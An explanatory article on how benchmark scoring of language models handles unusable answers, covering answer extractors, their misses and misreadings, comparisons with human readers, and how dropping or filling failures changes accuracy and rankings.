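# Instruction-following failure rates of open language models in benchmarks

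## What is an instruction-following failure in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models, which are systems that produce text in reply to a written request (the prompt). Because a benchmark can have thousands of questions, a program usually marks the responses, and the prompt includes an instruction about the form of the answer, such as "reply with one letter only". Some responses contain nothing the program can mark, because the model writes an essay, declines to answer or returns no text. These responses are called unusable answers, and their share of all responses is the failure rate. Researchers often report it as an "instruction-following failure rate", especially for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download and run. This name implies that the model disregarded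 the instruction, which is true of some unusable answers, but in other cases the model had no chance to follow it.

### From question to score

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Which planet has the greatest mass?" with the options A Mars, B Jupiter, C Venus and D Saturn. The test program builds a prompt from the question, the options and the instruction to reply with one letter. The model then generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, until it produces a stop marker or reaches the token budget, the maximum length the test allows. An extractor then finds the final answer in the response. The extractor is often a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain strings of characters, here perhaps a capital letter from A to D standing alone. If it finds B, the scoring rule compares B with the answer key and awards a point. The model's accuracy is its average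 score over all questions.

The evaluation pipeline is everything between the questions and the score. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research software library for building such pipelines, with separate components for preparing prompts, running the model, processing its output and reporting results. Processing may include searching for the chosen option and removing stray markers left over from the model's training. Some of this processing is specific to a single model.

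The extractor has a simple mathematical form, which Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write down explicitly. Let T be the set of all possible texts and Y the set of valid answers, here {A, B, C, D}. The extractor is a function

φ : T → Y ∪ {⊥}

where the symbol ⊥ stands for "no answer". For n responses s₁, …, sₙ,

failure rate = (number of responses with φ(sᵢ) = ⊥) / n.

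If 30 of 200 responses map to ⊥, the failure rate is 15% and the valid rate is 85%. The failure rate doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, so a model that replies "A" to every question has a failure rate of zero. It does depend on the extractor as well as the model. When Dwivedi and Soni replaced their first extractor with a more tolerant one, the failure rate of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 76% to 2% in one configuration. It is a separate decision whether to count unusable answers as wrong (strict accuracy) or exclude them (valid-only accuracy).

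Papers use several names for the same quantity. Dwivedi and Soni call it the parse failure rate. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, reports the valid rate as "coverage". Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, use "parseability rate" for the share of outputs that a standard program can read as structured data.

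### Which models, and which way of answering

Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, run only on services that their makers control or license. Open models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. People who test an open model on their own machines must set up much of what a closed service does without users seeing it.

Many open models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. A base model has learned only to continue text. After the planet question it may produce B or a second quiz question, since quiz questions tend to follow one another on web pages. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches the model to follow the instructions in a prompt. A tuned model is also designed for prompts in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. If the test program leaves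 the template out, even a tuned model can continue the text as a base model would.

Some benchmarks do not require the model to generate text. In log-probability scoring, the program selects whichever listed option the model rates as most probable as the next piece of text. This always yields a usable answer, so the failure rate is zero by construction. Instruction-following failures can therefore occur only when the model writes out its answer.

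### Kinds of unusable answer

The table sorts unusable answers by what went wrong, with an invented response to the planet question for each kind.

| Kind | Invented response (correct answer: B) | Did the model break the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong format | "Jupiter, which outweighs all the other planets together." | Yes |
| No commitment to an option | "Jupiter and Saturn are both very massive planets." | Yes |
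| Refusal or stated ignorance | "I am not able to answer this question." | Depends on whether the prompt allows it |
| Response over the token budget | "Let us compare the four. Mars has about a tenth of" | Only if the prompt ruled out reasoning |
| Endless repetition | "The planet is the planet is the planet is" | In form yes, but the text generation itself broke down |
| Empty output or service error | (no text) | Unknown, or no |

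A right answer in the wrong format is the clearest case of a model not doing what the prompt asked, and the case in which the score is most misleading about the model's knowledge. In *TriEval* (2026), a small test of truthfulness, three open models returned a single letter as instructed. The closed model Claude Haiku named the correct option and explained it at length, but scored 0%. The extractor partly caused this score, because the published code takes the first letter of the response as the answer, so a reply that opens with "The" is recorded as T.

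Sometimes a response doesn't make clear which answer the model chose. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models had to label a person's behaviour "good" or "bad", and Llama 2 13B often added long explanations that contained both words. A model can also do a different task from the one it was given. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick the option that describes how a given program fares on hidden tests. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes began to write its own program, and CodeGemma, a Google model for programming, criticised the code in general terms without choosing an option. More tolerant extraction would not help with these responses, since they contain no answer.

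Refusals are harder to classify. One model in Zhao and colleagues' test wrongly declined a programming question as unrelated to computer science. By contrast, when the researchers behind *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, removed the images from questions that depended on them, models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned a correctly formatted record with an empty answer field and a note that the figure was missing. That response follows the format and is arguably the best one available, but it counts as wrong under the scoring rule. Classification also depends on the answer options. In *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (2024), Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues let models answer "I do not know" as well as yes or no, so admitting ignorance was a valid answer.

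Whether a response that runs over the token budget counts as an instruction-following failure depends largely on what the prompt permitted. A model that reasons at length after being told to give one letter has disobeyed the instruction. If the prompt allowed reasoning, the tester chose the limit, and the model may not have been told about it. Over-budget responses are common. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that 65% of responses on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, hit the limit. Failure rates on that test ranged from 5.4% to 12.4%, and most of the failures were incomplete responses. In *templar* (2026), which concerns structured radiology reports, a strict extractor rejected 115 of 409 outputs from locally run models, mostly because they were truncated.

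A model can also use up its token budget by repeating itself in an endless loop, which it would not have finished under any limit. Neveditsin and colleagues tested seven small open models on clinical notes and found that such loops caused most of the cases in which their extractor found no structured object.

Empty outputs give the least information about the model. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank. Three open models produced 35 of them: Ministral 3 14B Base had 22, GPT-OSS 120B had seven and Gemma 4 26B had six. The closed Claude Fable 5 had the other six. Four of Gemma's six were failed requests in which the expected answer field was missing. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two open models, both available only from one hosting company, returned an error whenever the prompt restricted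 the reply to a bare whole number, but answered normally without that restriction. The company's server labelled the error as a successful reply, so a test program that checks only the label would record an empty response from the model. The format instruction caused the failure, but the fault lay in the hosting software.

Researchers differ in how far they separate these kinds of failure. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) has separate columns for failed calls to a model's service, empty outputs and invalid answers. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes two rounds of marking. A pure formatting error can count as correct in the second round, but refusals and responses over the token limit stay wrong in both. *FinChart-Bench* (2025) attributes both badly structured answers and missing responses to weak instruction following. That label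 fits the first two rows of the table well, but it is too strong for a total that includes the other four.

### Tests built to measure instruction following

Readers can easily confuse a failure rate with a score on a benchmark that tests instruction following itself. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these benchmarks, IFEval. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can check. There are 25 kinds of instruction, such as using no commas, writing at least a given number of words, putting the whole output in JSON (a standard format for structured data) or ending with an exact phrase. Under the strict criterion, the program checks the response as it stands. Under the loose criterion, it also checks versions with the asterisks for bold type, the first line, the last line or any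 combination of these removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict criterion and 79.3% under the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1% and 47.0%.

One of IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction is "Answer with one of the following options", which is almost exactly the instruction in a multiple-choice benchmark. IFEval scores only whether the model complies, not whether the chosen option is true, and the researchers selected the instructions because a program can verify them. In a test of medicine or history, the format instruction is there to make scoring easier, and compliance is measured only as a by-product.

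A failure count obtained as a by-product of scoring can be too high or too low. It includes service errors and exhausted token budgets, which overstate disobedience. It also misses disobedience that doesn't affect the score. For example, "The answer is B" breaks an instruction to give only one letter, but a tolerant extractor reads it as B and records no failure. A typical knowledge benchmark also repeats one easy instruction thousands of times, while IFBench, a harder 2025 successor to IFEval, covers 58 types of constraint according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A model can do badly on IFBench and still answer every multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D.

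Some researchers nevertheless use this by-product to measure instruction-following ability. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* does so with coverage. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5-VL reached nearly 100% coverage on every dataset and prompt format, while the older open model LLaVA-1.5 fell as low as 56% on one dataset when the options were labeled with lowercase letters. Because that minimum depends on the label style, it would be rash to read it as the model's general level of instruction following.

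### How researchers came to report the rate

Instruction-following failures were at first a nuisance in scoring benchmarks. *KoLA* (2023), a benchmark of world knowledge, lists "Disregarding Instruction" among the practical obstacles to scoring, along with prompts that were too long for some models. In 2024, open models that gave few usable answers were a problem for several papers, and one solution was to leave them out.

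*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) uses two-option questions about the look and sound of text, for instance whether words rhyme or a sentence ends in a punctuation mark. Each prompt ended with "(Respond in one letter and nothing else)", and the program allowed five tokens for the response. Smaller open models, among them LLaMA 7B, Mistral and Mixtral, almost never replied with A or B. Lee and Lim called their responses "gibberish" and excluded the models, arguing that such output gave no meaningful data about the ability under test. That argument is fair for their question, but the exclusion means the accuracy tables don't show how often these models failed to follow the instruction.

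Nous Hermes Yi 34B, an open model that stayed in the comparison, averaged 30.7% and scored 4% on palindromes, where guessing between two options would give about 50%. Scores that low suggest that unusable answers were counted as wrong. LLaVA 34B, a version of the same model that can also process images, averaged 54.9%. Lee and Lim attribute the gain to better instruction following, not to the images.

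Other papers kept the models and tabulated their invalid replies in an appendix. Bajpai and colleagues did this for 742 difficult science questions. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave invalid replies to 75.3% of them and the tuned version to 0.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave none. For Llama 2 13B, the rate was higher in the tuned version (2.6%) than in the base version (0.8%). The open models were limited to three tokens and the closed ones to 1,000, so the two groups' rates are not directly comparable.

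In the hardest version of their test, with nine options and no worked example in the prompt, Zhao and colleagues report in their appendix a failure rate of 60.2% for CodeGemma and 48.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. No closed model exceeded 3.9%. They took the closed models' low rates as evidence that their prompt and extractor were well designed, attributed the high rates to the open models' weaker ability to understand prompts, and made no further attempt to reduce them. Their figures only partly fit that explanation. CodeQwen1.5, an open model of similar size, had no failures in the same test, and adding one worked example to the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 48.2% to 12.2%. The closed models' low rates show that the set-up suited those models, but not whether it suited the open ones.

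## How does a scorer decide that an answer is unusable?

Whether a response counts as unusable depends on how the extractor searches it. Extractors range from a strict comparison with the list of options to a second language model that reads the whole response. An extractor can miss an answer or mistake a stray letter or number for one, and the failure rate does not reveal the second kind of error.

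### Kinds of extractor

The strictest method is exact match. The program compares the whole response, or one marked field within it, with the valid answers. For the planet question, it accepts "B" and rejects "B, Jupiter". The marked field may be an entry in a structured record or, in mathematics, a final result boxed using the typesetting language LaTeX.

A pattern extractor looks for a phrase that usually introduces the answer, such as "the answer is", and takes what follows. Prompts often tell the model to end with that phrase. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, labelled A to J, and its scoring code searches for "answer is" followed by one of those letters. The pattern, reproduced in *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), does not require the letter to stand alone, so "The answer is Jupiter" would count as J. One pattern is seldom enough. *Right Answer, Wrong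 Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) used 18, tuned on sample responses, to cover forms such as "Answer: (A)" and "correct answer is" with the letter on the next line.

A looser rule takes the first or last capital letter that stands alone and matches an option. Taking the first suits models that answer and then explain, while taking the last suits models that reason before they answer. Either version can mistake an ordinary English word for an answer. The "A" in "A patient with chest pain" could be read as option A, and in a ten-option test the pronoun "I" is also an option label.

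Many programs chain these rules, moving to the next only when the previous one finds nothing. MMLU-Pro's chain looks for "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for the last standalone letter, and finally picks an option at random. Because of the random guess, every response yields a valid answer and the failure rate is zero. For *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a chain for arithmetic after analysing more than 5,000 responses. It looks for a boxed result, then a phrase such as "The answer is", then code blocks or other formatted text, and then applies rules specific to each task. They report that it succeeds on 98.7% of responses. They also had to check that the extracted numbers were solutions, because a model asked for the largest number in a list may repeat the list first.

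The last method is to have another language model read the response. An extraction model receives the question, the options and the response, and returns either the option given in the response or a note that there is no valid answer. A judge model also receives the correct answer, and decides whether the response matches it.

### Misses and misreadings

A miss occurs when an extractor finds nothing in a response that contains an answer. Misses inflate a model's failure rate. A misreading occurs when an extractor returns an answer that the response did not give. If the response gave no answer, the misreading hides a failure.

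Six invented responses to the planet question (A Mars, B Jupiter, C Venus, D Saturn) show both errors. The exact-match rule requires the response to be a single letter. The pattern rule requires "answer is" followed by a standalone letter. The first-letter rule takes the first standalone capital from A to D. A dash means the extractor found no answer.

| Response | Exact match | Pattern | First letter | Human reader |
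|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "B" | B | – | B | B |
| 2. "The answer is B." | – | B | B | B |
| 3. "A gas giant must be the heaviest, and Jupiter is the largest: B" | – | – | A | B |
| 4. "The answer is Jupiter." | – | – | – | B |
| 5. "A planet's mass depends on its size and density." | – | – | A | – |
| 6. "The answer is D." | – | D | D | D |
| **Failure rate** | 83% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| **Accuracy (unusable counts as wrong)** | 17% | 17% | 33% | 67% |

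The exact-match and pattern rules give the same accuracy, but each credits a different response, and their only errors here are misses. The first-letter rule has the same failure rate as the human reader only because two of its errors cancel out. It misses the obvious choice of Jupiter in response 4, and it hides the failure in response 5 by reading the article "A" as choosing Mars. Its accuracy is still half of what it should be. Taking the last standalone letter instead would read response 3 correctly but would still count response 5 as choosing Mars.

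A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that an extractor works. In an extreme case, *TriEval*'s code recorded T for replies opening with "The". Numerical answers can be misread in subtler ways. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found many such errors in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. They began with the scoring code published on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions and benchmarks. That code finds the word for "answer" in the language of the question, deletes all commas after it, and takes the last number, treating a full stop as the decimal point. A French response may write two thousand as "2.000", which the code reads as 2. The code would also read "3,50" as 350.

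With this code, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. When Peter and colleagues at Google changed only how the code handled number formats, the French score rose by about 10 percentage points. Correcting badly translated questions added another 8.4. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, scored 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it often wrote its results in Bengali numerals, which the code did not convert. After both kinds of correction, it scored 91.2%. Both the closed and the open model lost points because the code misread their numbers, but a reader who saw only the original scores would have blamed the models' grasp of French or Bengali.

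### A change of extractor from 76% to 2%

Dwivedi and Soni changed extractors in a study of how worked examples affect news classification. They gave five models 200 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories categorized as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. They instructed the models to respond with only the category name, included zero to eight worked examples in the prompt, and set a token budget of 20.

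Their score is macro-averaged F1. For each category, precision P is the share of articles with that predicted label that really belong to the category, and recall R is the share of the category's articles that the model labelled correctly. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the macro average is the plain mean of the four F1 values. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

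| Worked examples | Failure rate, original extractor | Failure rate, replacement | F1, original extractor | F1, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2.0% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five examples, F1 tripled. With no examples, Llama 3.3 70B would rank fourth of the five models on the original score but ranks first on the corrected one.

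Dwivedi and Soni attribute the failures to wordy responses. As a typical case, they give a sentence that summarises the article and ends "I would classify this as: World", with the category in bold. They write that the original extractor rejected it because of the colon and the bold markers. But the code they print would return World, because it converts the response to lower case and looks for the four category names anywhere in it. The example also does not fit the test, because it has 20 words as well as punctuation, and a budget of 20 tokens would have cut it off before the last word, "World".

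The reported results are more decisively inconsistent with the printed code. Any response that the replacement reads as World, Sports or Business contains that word, so the original would have accepted it too. The replacement can therefore recover only responses that spell Science/Technology differently, for instance with a space instead of the slash. With five examples, the number of unusable answers fell from 152 to 4, so at least 148 of the 200 responses would have to be variant spellings of Science/Technology, a category to which only 51 articles belong. At least 97 of those labels would be wrong. Even if every other usable response were correct, F1 could not exceed about 0.50, but the reported value is 0.785.

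Either the experiment's original extractor differed from the printed one, or the two sets of scores come from different responses. An exact-match rule would fit the description better, because it would reject short replies such as "Category: World" that fit into 20 tokens. Some part of the evaluation pipeline very probably caused most of the 152 failures, since the same model later gave usable answers to the same articles. But the published material does not establish that the extractor alone was responsible, or that Llama 3.3 70B became wordier as the number of examples grew.

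### What each rule in a chain catches

A study that reports how many responses each rule caught is much more informative than one that gives only a single failure rate. Nowak and colleagues reported these counts for 13 open models on MMLU-Pro. They were testing a new multiple-choice format meant to reduce a model's tendency to favour a particular letter or position. Every option is labelled with a dash, and the model has to write out the full text of its choice. A small additional model then selects the option closest in meaning to the extracted text.

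Their chain adapts MMLU-Pro's rules to full-text answers:

1. Take the text after the last "answer is".
2. If that phrase is missing, take the text after the last "Answer:".
3. Otherwise, search the response for the exact wording of one of the options.
4. Otherwise, take the last sentence.

A random choice remains for responses in which all four rules find nothing. It was necessary only once in the whole MMLU-Pro experiment.

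For ten of the 13 models, the "answer is" rule caught more than 95% of responses. It caught 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and fewer for two DeepSeek models: 83.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 72.8% for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the second by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and the rule caught 98.6% of responses from Alibaba's own tuned version. Nowak and colleagues read the DeepSeek responses that the rule missed and found mostly formatting problems, such as missing spaces.

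A program with only the "answer is" rule would have reported failure rates of 27% and 16% for the DeepSeek models, 8% for GPT-OSS 20B and under 5% for the rest. These figures overstate the problem, because a missing space does not make an answer unclear to a human reader. The full chain reports practically zero failures for all of them, but it can hide real failures. Its last-sentence rule, which handled 17% of the responses from R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, accepts any sentence. If a response ends without a decision, the matching step still selects the closest option, and the failure is scored as an ordinary right or wrong answer.

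### Pattern extractors against human readers

People have to read the responses to find out how many answers an extractor misses or misreads. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale for three software packages for running benchmarks. One of them, LM Evaluation Harness, supplied the scores for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face. Yu and colleagues collected responses from a range of mostly open models, had people label the final answer in each response in two rounds, and measured how often each package's patterns returned the same answer.

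OpenCompass's patterns agreed with the human labels on 74.4% of 4,482 responses to prompts that did not prescribe a format, compared with 67.8% for LM Evaluation Harness and 39.8% for UltraEval. LM Evaluation Harness did worst on mathematics, at 20.9%. All three did better on a separate set of 4,961 responses, whose prompts restricted the format more. OpenCompass reached 79.4% on that set, LM Evaluation Harness 81.1% and UltraEval 57.2%. The disagreements include both answers the patterns missed and answers they misread.

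Errors of this size can greatly change a benchmark result. The tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with LM Evaluation Harness's extraction rules, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's. Yu and colleagues kept the prompts and generation settings the same, so the extraction rules account for the difference. The rules also affected rankings. On a test of everyday knowledge, InternLM2 1.8B, a small Chinese model, came first of ten models under UltraEval's rules and fifth under OpenCompass's. These results reflect the packages' rules in 2024, which may have changed since.

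Molfese and colleagues compared patterns and human readers under four different prompts. They ran eight tuned open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, and had four annotators read 1,000 of the responses, 250 for each prompt. Annotators could record that a response had no valid answer. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

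where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. The table shows kappa multiplied by 100, so that 100 is perfect agreement.

| Prompt | Failure rate by patterns (all responses) | Failure rate by human readers (sample) | Agreement of patterns with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required format | 5.5% | 6.4% | 90.7 |
| Reasoning, then "Answer:" and a letter | 8.2% | 11.6% | 84.3 |
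| Only "Answer:" and a letter | 0.6% | 2.0% | 97.9 |
| Five worked examples | 0.8% | 3.2% | 97.3 |

Pattern matching worked well when responses were short and regular, but less well when the model reasoned first. The scoring method therefore affected whether reasoning appeared to help. With pattern matching, the models averaged 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they answered with only a letter, compared with 60.3% and 58.0% when an extraction model was used.

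The human annotators found more failures than the patterns did under every prompt, 5.8% on average against 3.8%, even though people can understand an answer in any format. This is mainly because the annotators rejected 23 of the 1,000 responses for contradicting themselves. In one, the model explained that most Venus figurines, a type of prehistoric statuette, come from Europe, but finished with "Answer: B. Africa", from which a pattern extracts B. The annotators also rejected 15 responses that had reached the 512-token limit, 12 that did not engage with the options, six refusals, and two that attached the wrong letter to an option's text.

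It is debatable whether a pattern misreads a self-contradictory response. A teacher marking an exam would probably accept the final line as the student's answer and mark it wrong. Without the 23 contradictions, the human failure rate would be 3.5%, close to the patterns' 3.8%. The comparison therefore depends on whether "the model's answer" means its last statement or the conclusion that its reasoning supports, which the annotators had to decide before they started.

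Molfese and colleagues also compared log-probability scoring with the models' written answers. When no format was required, log-probability scoring had an agreement of only 74.7 with the human readers. The option with the highest probability at the start of a response is often not the one the model gives in its written answer.

### Models that read the response

Yu and colleagues proposed replacing patterns with xFinder, a set of small models trained for extraction on 26,900 labelled responses. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, agreed with the human labels on 93.4% of the unrestricted responses, and a version with 8 billion parameters agreed on 95.2%. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, agreed on 69.6%. The xFinder models had an advantage over GPT-4 and the patterns because their training labels used the same definition of a final answer as the test labels.

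In the independent test by Molfese and colleagues, xFinder again beat patterns on average, with a kappa of about 95 against 92.5. The gain was largest for responses with reasoning, where patterns were weakest; the larger version of xFinder reached 89.7 and patterns reached 84.3. With a bare letter or worked examples, the difference was half a point or less, so an extraction model adds little to a test with a strict and simple format.

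xFinder's typical error was to return an answer where the annotators saw no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, and the larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of them as invalid. It marked 10.9% of another 1,000 responses, which argued for several options at once. The smaller model marked less than 1% of each set as invalid. An extraction model with this tendency lowers the measured failure rate.

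An extraction model may answer the question itself. To test this, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options and stated that one was correct, without naming it. The right output is "no valid answer". On MMLU-Redux questions, the larger xFinder model chose an option for 58.9% of these texts, and 68.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The test program would have counted those correct choices in the tested model's score. These texts were designed to mislead, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens with ordinary responses, but a benchmark with many evasive answers would be vulnerable to this error.

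A judge model that is given the correct answer has less need to solve the question itself. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, uses three open models as judges and averages their verdicts. Its appendix compares the judges with pattern extraction and a human annotator on 100 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three open models were prompted to use the phrase "the answer is X" and answered every question, which gave 1,200 responses to mark. The table shows accuracy as measured by pattern extraction before the slash and by the human annotator after it.

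| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 / 89 | 56 / 66 | 57 / 92 | 42 / 50 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79 / 85 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 90 | 54 / 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 / 80 | 59 / 59 | 82 / 93 | 46 / 46 |

The patterns scored Gemma accurately on three of the four benchmarks but underrated the other two models on all four. On MMLU, the patterns put Gemma one point ahead of Qwen, while the human put it five points behind. On MMLU-Pro, the patterns showed a tie where the human found a gap of 14 points. On GSM8K, the patterns put Gemma at least 23 points ahead of both rivals, although all three models were actually within three points of each other. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the discrepancies to differences in how the models use bold type, italics and boxes, with Gemma keeping more closely to the requested format.

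A sample of 100 questions is too small to prove that Qwen knows more than Gemma on MMLU, where the human's counts for the two models differ by only five. The evidence about the extractor is stronger, because its patterns and the human marked the same responses. All three models are open and of recent design, so the problem is not that weak models produced text nobody could mark.

The judges came within two points of the human count in all twelve comparisons. One judge belongs to the same Qwen family as a model under test, but the judges did not consistently favour that model. They scored it one point too low on MMLU and two points too high on GPQA. The researchers conclude that minor formatting differences should count only in tests of instruction following such as IFEval, though not every benchmark builder agrees. Their method also hides the failure rate, because the judge may reply only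 that the answer is true or false. An essay with no conclusion therefore receives the same verdict as a confidently stated wrong letter.

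## How do unusable answers enter the accuracy score?

When the extractor finds no answer, the test program can count the response as wrong, leave it out of the average or pick an answer at random. The three rules give different accuracies for the same responses, and the differences can be large enough to change which model ranks first.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a model responds to n questions, u of the responses are usable and c of those are correct. The valid rate is v = u/n and the valid-only accuracy is a = c/u. Strict accuracy divides by all the questions:

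strict accuracy = c/n = va.

A program can also replace each unusable answer with a random guess, as MMLU-Pro's scoring code does. With k options, a guess is right with probability 1/k, so the expected score is

random-fill accuracy = va + (1 − v)/k.

What a tester often wants to know is the accuracy the model would have had if every response had contained a readable answer. Let q be the share of the unusable answers that would then have been right. This full accuracy is

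full accuracy = va + (1 − v)q.

The value of q is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Full accuracy therefore lies between va and va + (1 − v). The width of that interval, 1 − v, is the failure rate.

Each scoring rule implies a value for q. Strict accuracy sets q to 0, and random fill sets it to 1/k. Valid-only accuracy sets q to a, because va + (1 − v)a = a. Dropping the unusable answers therefore gives the same score as assuming the model would have done as well on them as on the usable ones.

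In an invented example, two models respond to the same 1,000 four-option questions. Model A gives 980 usable answers, 686 of them right, so its share of usable answers (v) is 0.98 and its accuracy on those answers (a) is 0.70. Model B gives 800 usable answers, 640 of them right, so v = 0.80 and a = 0.80.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.6% | 64.0% | A by 4.6 points |
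| Valid-only | 70.0% | 80.0% | B by 10.0 points |
| Random fill | 69.1% | 69.0% | A by 0.1 points |
| Bounds on full accuracy | 68.6–70.6% | 64.0–84.0% | Undecided |

The bounds overlap, so we can't tell from these counts which model would have scored higher if every answer had been readable. Model B would certainly have scored higher if it had gotten more than 33% of its 200 unusable answers right, and certainly lower if it had gotten fewer than 23% right. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the ranking depends on whether B had some idea of the answer in those 200 cases.

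With random fill, the ranking of A and B depends mostly on luck. A's expected lead is one question in 1,000, but the 220 random guesses give the gap a standard deviation of about six questions, so B would come first in nearly half of all runs.

A company that plans to feed B's replies into software that accepts only a letter needs strict accuracy rather than full accuracy, because the software will receive the right letter 64% of the time. Full accuracy is useful to someone who wants to know how much medicine or history the model has learned. But it is partly hypothetical, because even a better extractor can't find an answer in a response that repeats itself endlessly.

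### When dropping is harmless

Valid-only accuracy exceeds full accuracy by (1 − v)(a − q), where v is the share of answers that are usable, a is the model's accuracy on those answers, and q is the accuracy it would have had on the rest. The error is zero if a and q are equal. Its size depends on whether the unusable answers are what statisticians call missing completely at random, missing at random, or missing not at random.

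Data are missing completely at random if the failures are unrelated to the questions or the answers. An overloaded server that loses one request in 20 produces failures of this kind. Dropping them leaves fewer responses to average but doesn't bias the score.

Data are confusingly called "missing at random" if the failures depend on something the tester has recorded but are otherwise unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. Suppose model B is asked 500 short questions and 500 long ones. It gives a usable answer to every short question and gets 460 right (92%). It gives 300 usable answers to the long questions and gets 180 of those right (60%). The valid-only score of 80% is too high because 500 of the 800 usable answers are to short questions. The tester can correct this by weighting the two groups equally, as in the benchmark, which gives (92% + 60%)/2 = 76%.

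Data are missing not at random if failures depend on whether the answer would have been right, even among questions that match on every recorded feature. B may produce a clear letter for long questions it can answer and ramble on those it can't. If its accuracy on the 200 missing questions would have been at chance, its full accuracy is about 69%, and weighting by length does not reveal this. The usable answers would look the same whether full accuracy was 76% or 69%. A test can show that failures are not completely random, but the recorded data alone cannot rule out that they still depend on correctness after accounting for the recorded features.

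The problem is much older than language models. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) discuss customer ratings, where people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave a review. They cite a count of papers in leading economics journals, which found that nearly 40% reported missing data and about 70% of those dropped the affected observations. They also derive bounds on an average with missing values, which they credit to the economist Charles Manski. For a score of 0 or 1, these are the bounds given above, and they are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is certain to contain the true value without further assumptions.

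A second measurement that exists for every case can narrow the interval. Chen and colleagues had language models read customer-service conversations and assess how satisfied the customer was, including in cases with no rating. In experiments that combined real conversations with simulated elements, this made the intervals about 89% narrower. The assessment can be inaccurate, but among cases with the same true rating and other recorded facts, it must not help predict whether the customer left a rating. In a multiple-choice test, the model's most probable option might serve as the second measurement, since it exists even when the written answer is unusable. The tester would first have to argue that it meets the same condition.

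### Testing whether the failures are random

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of language models as judges, checked its missing answers in some detail. It asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a forum comment was appropriate. Each item came either on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the same conversation, to test whether those verdicts shifted the next one. Of 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.09%) contained no verdict that the extractor could read, and the main analysis excludes them.

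The failure rate was 9.71% for items on their own, 6.29% after mostly "no" verdicts, 7.38% after mostly "yes" verdicts and 6.96% after an even mix. To see whether chance could explain such differences, Temkit used a chi-squared test, which adds up

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

over all the conditions, for usable and unusable answers separately. O is the observed count and E is the count one would expect if every condition had the same failure rate. With four conditions, chance alone pushes χ² above 7.8 only 5% of the time. The observed value was 96.58, so the failures were not missing completely at random.

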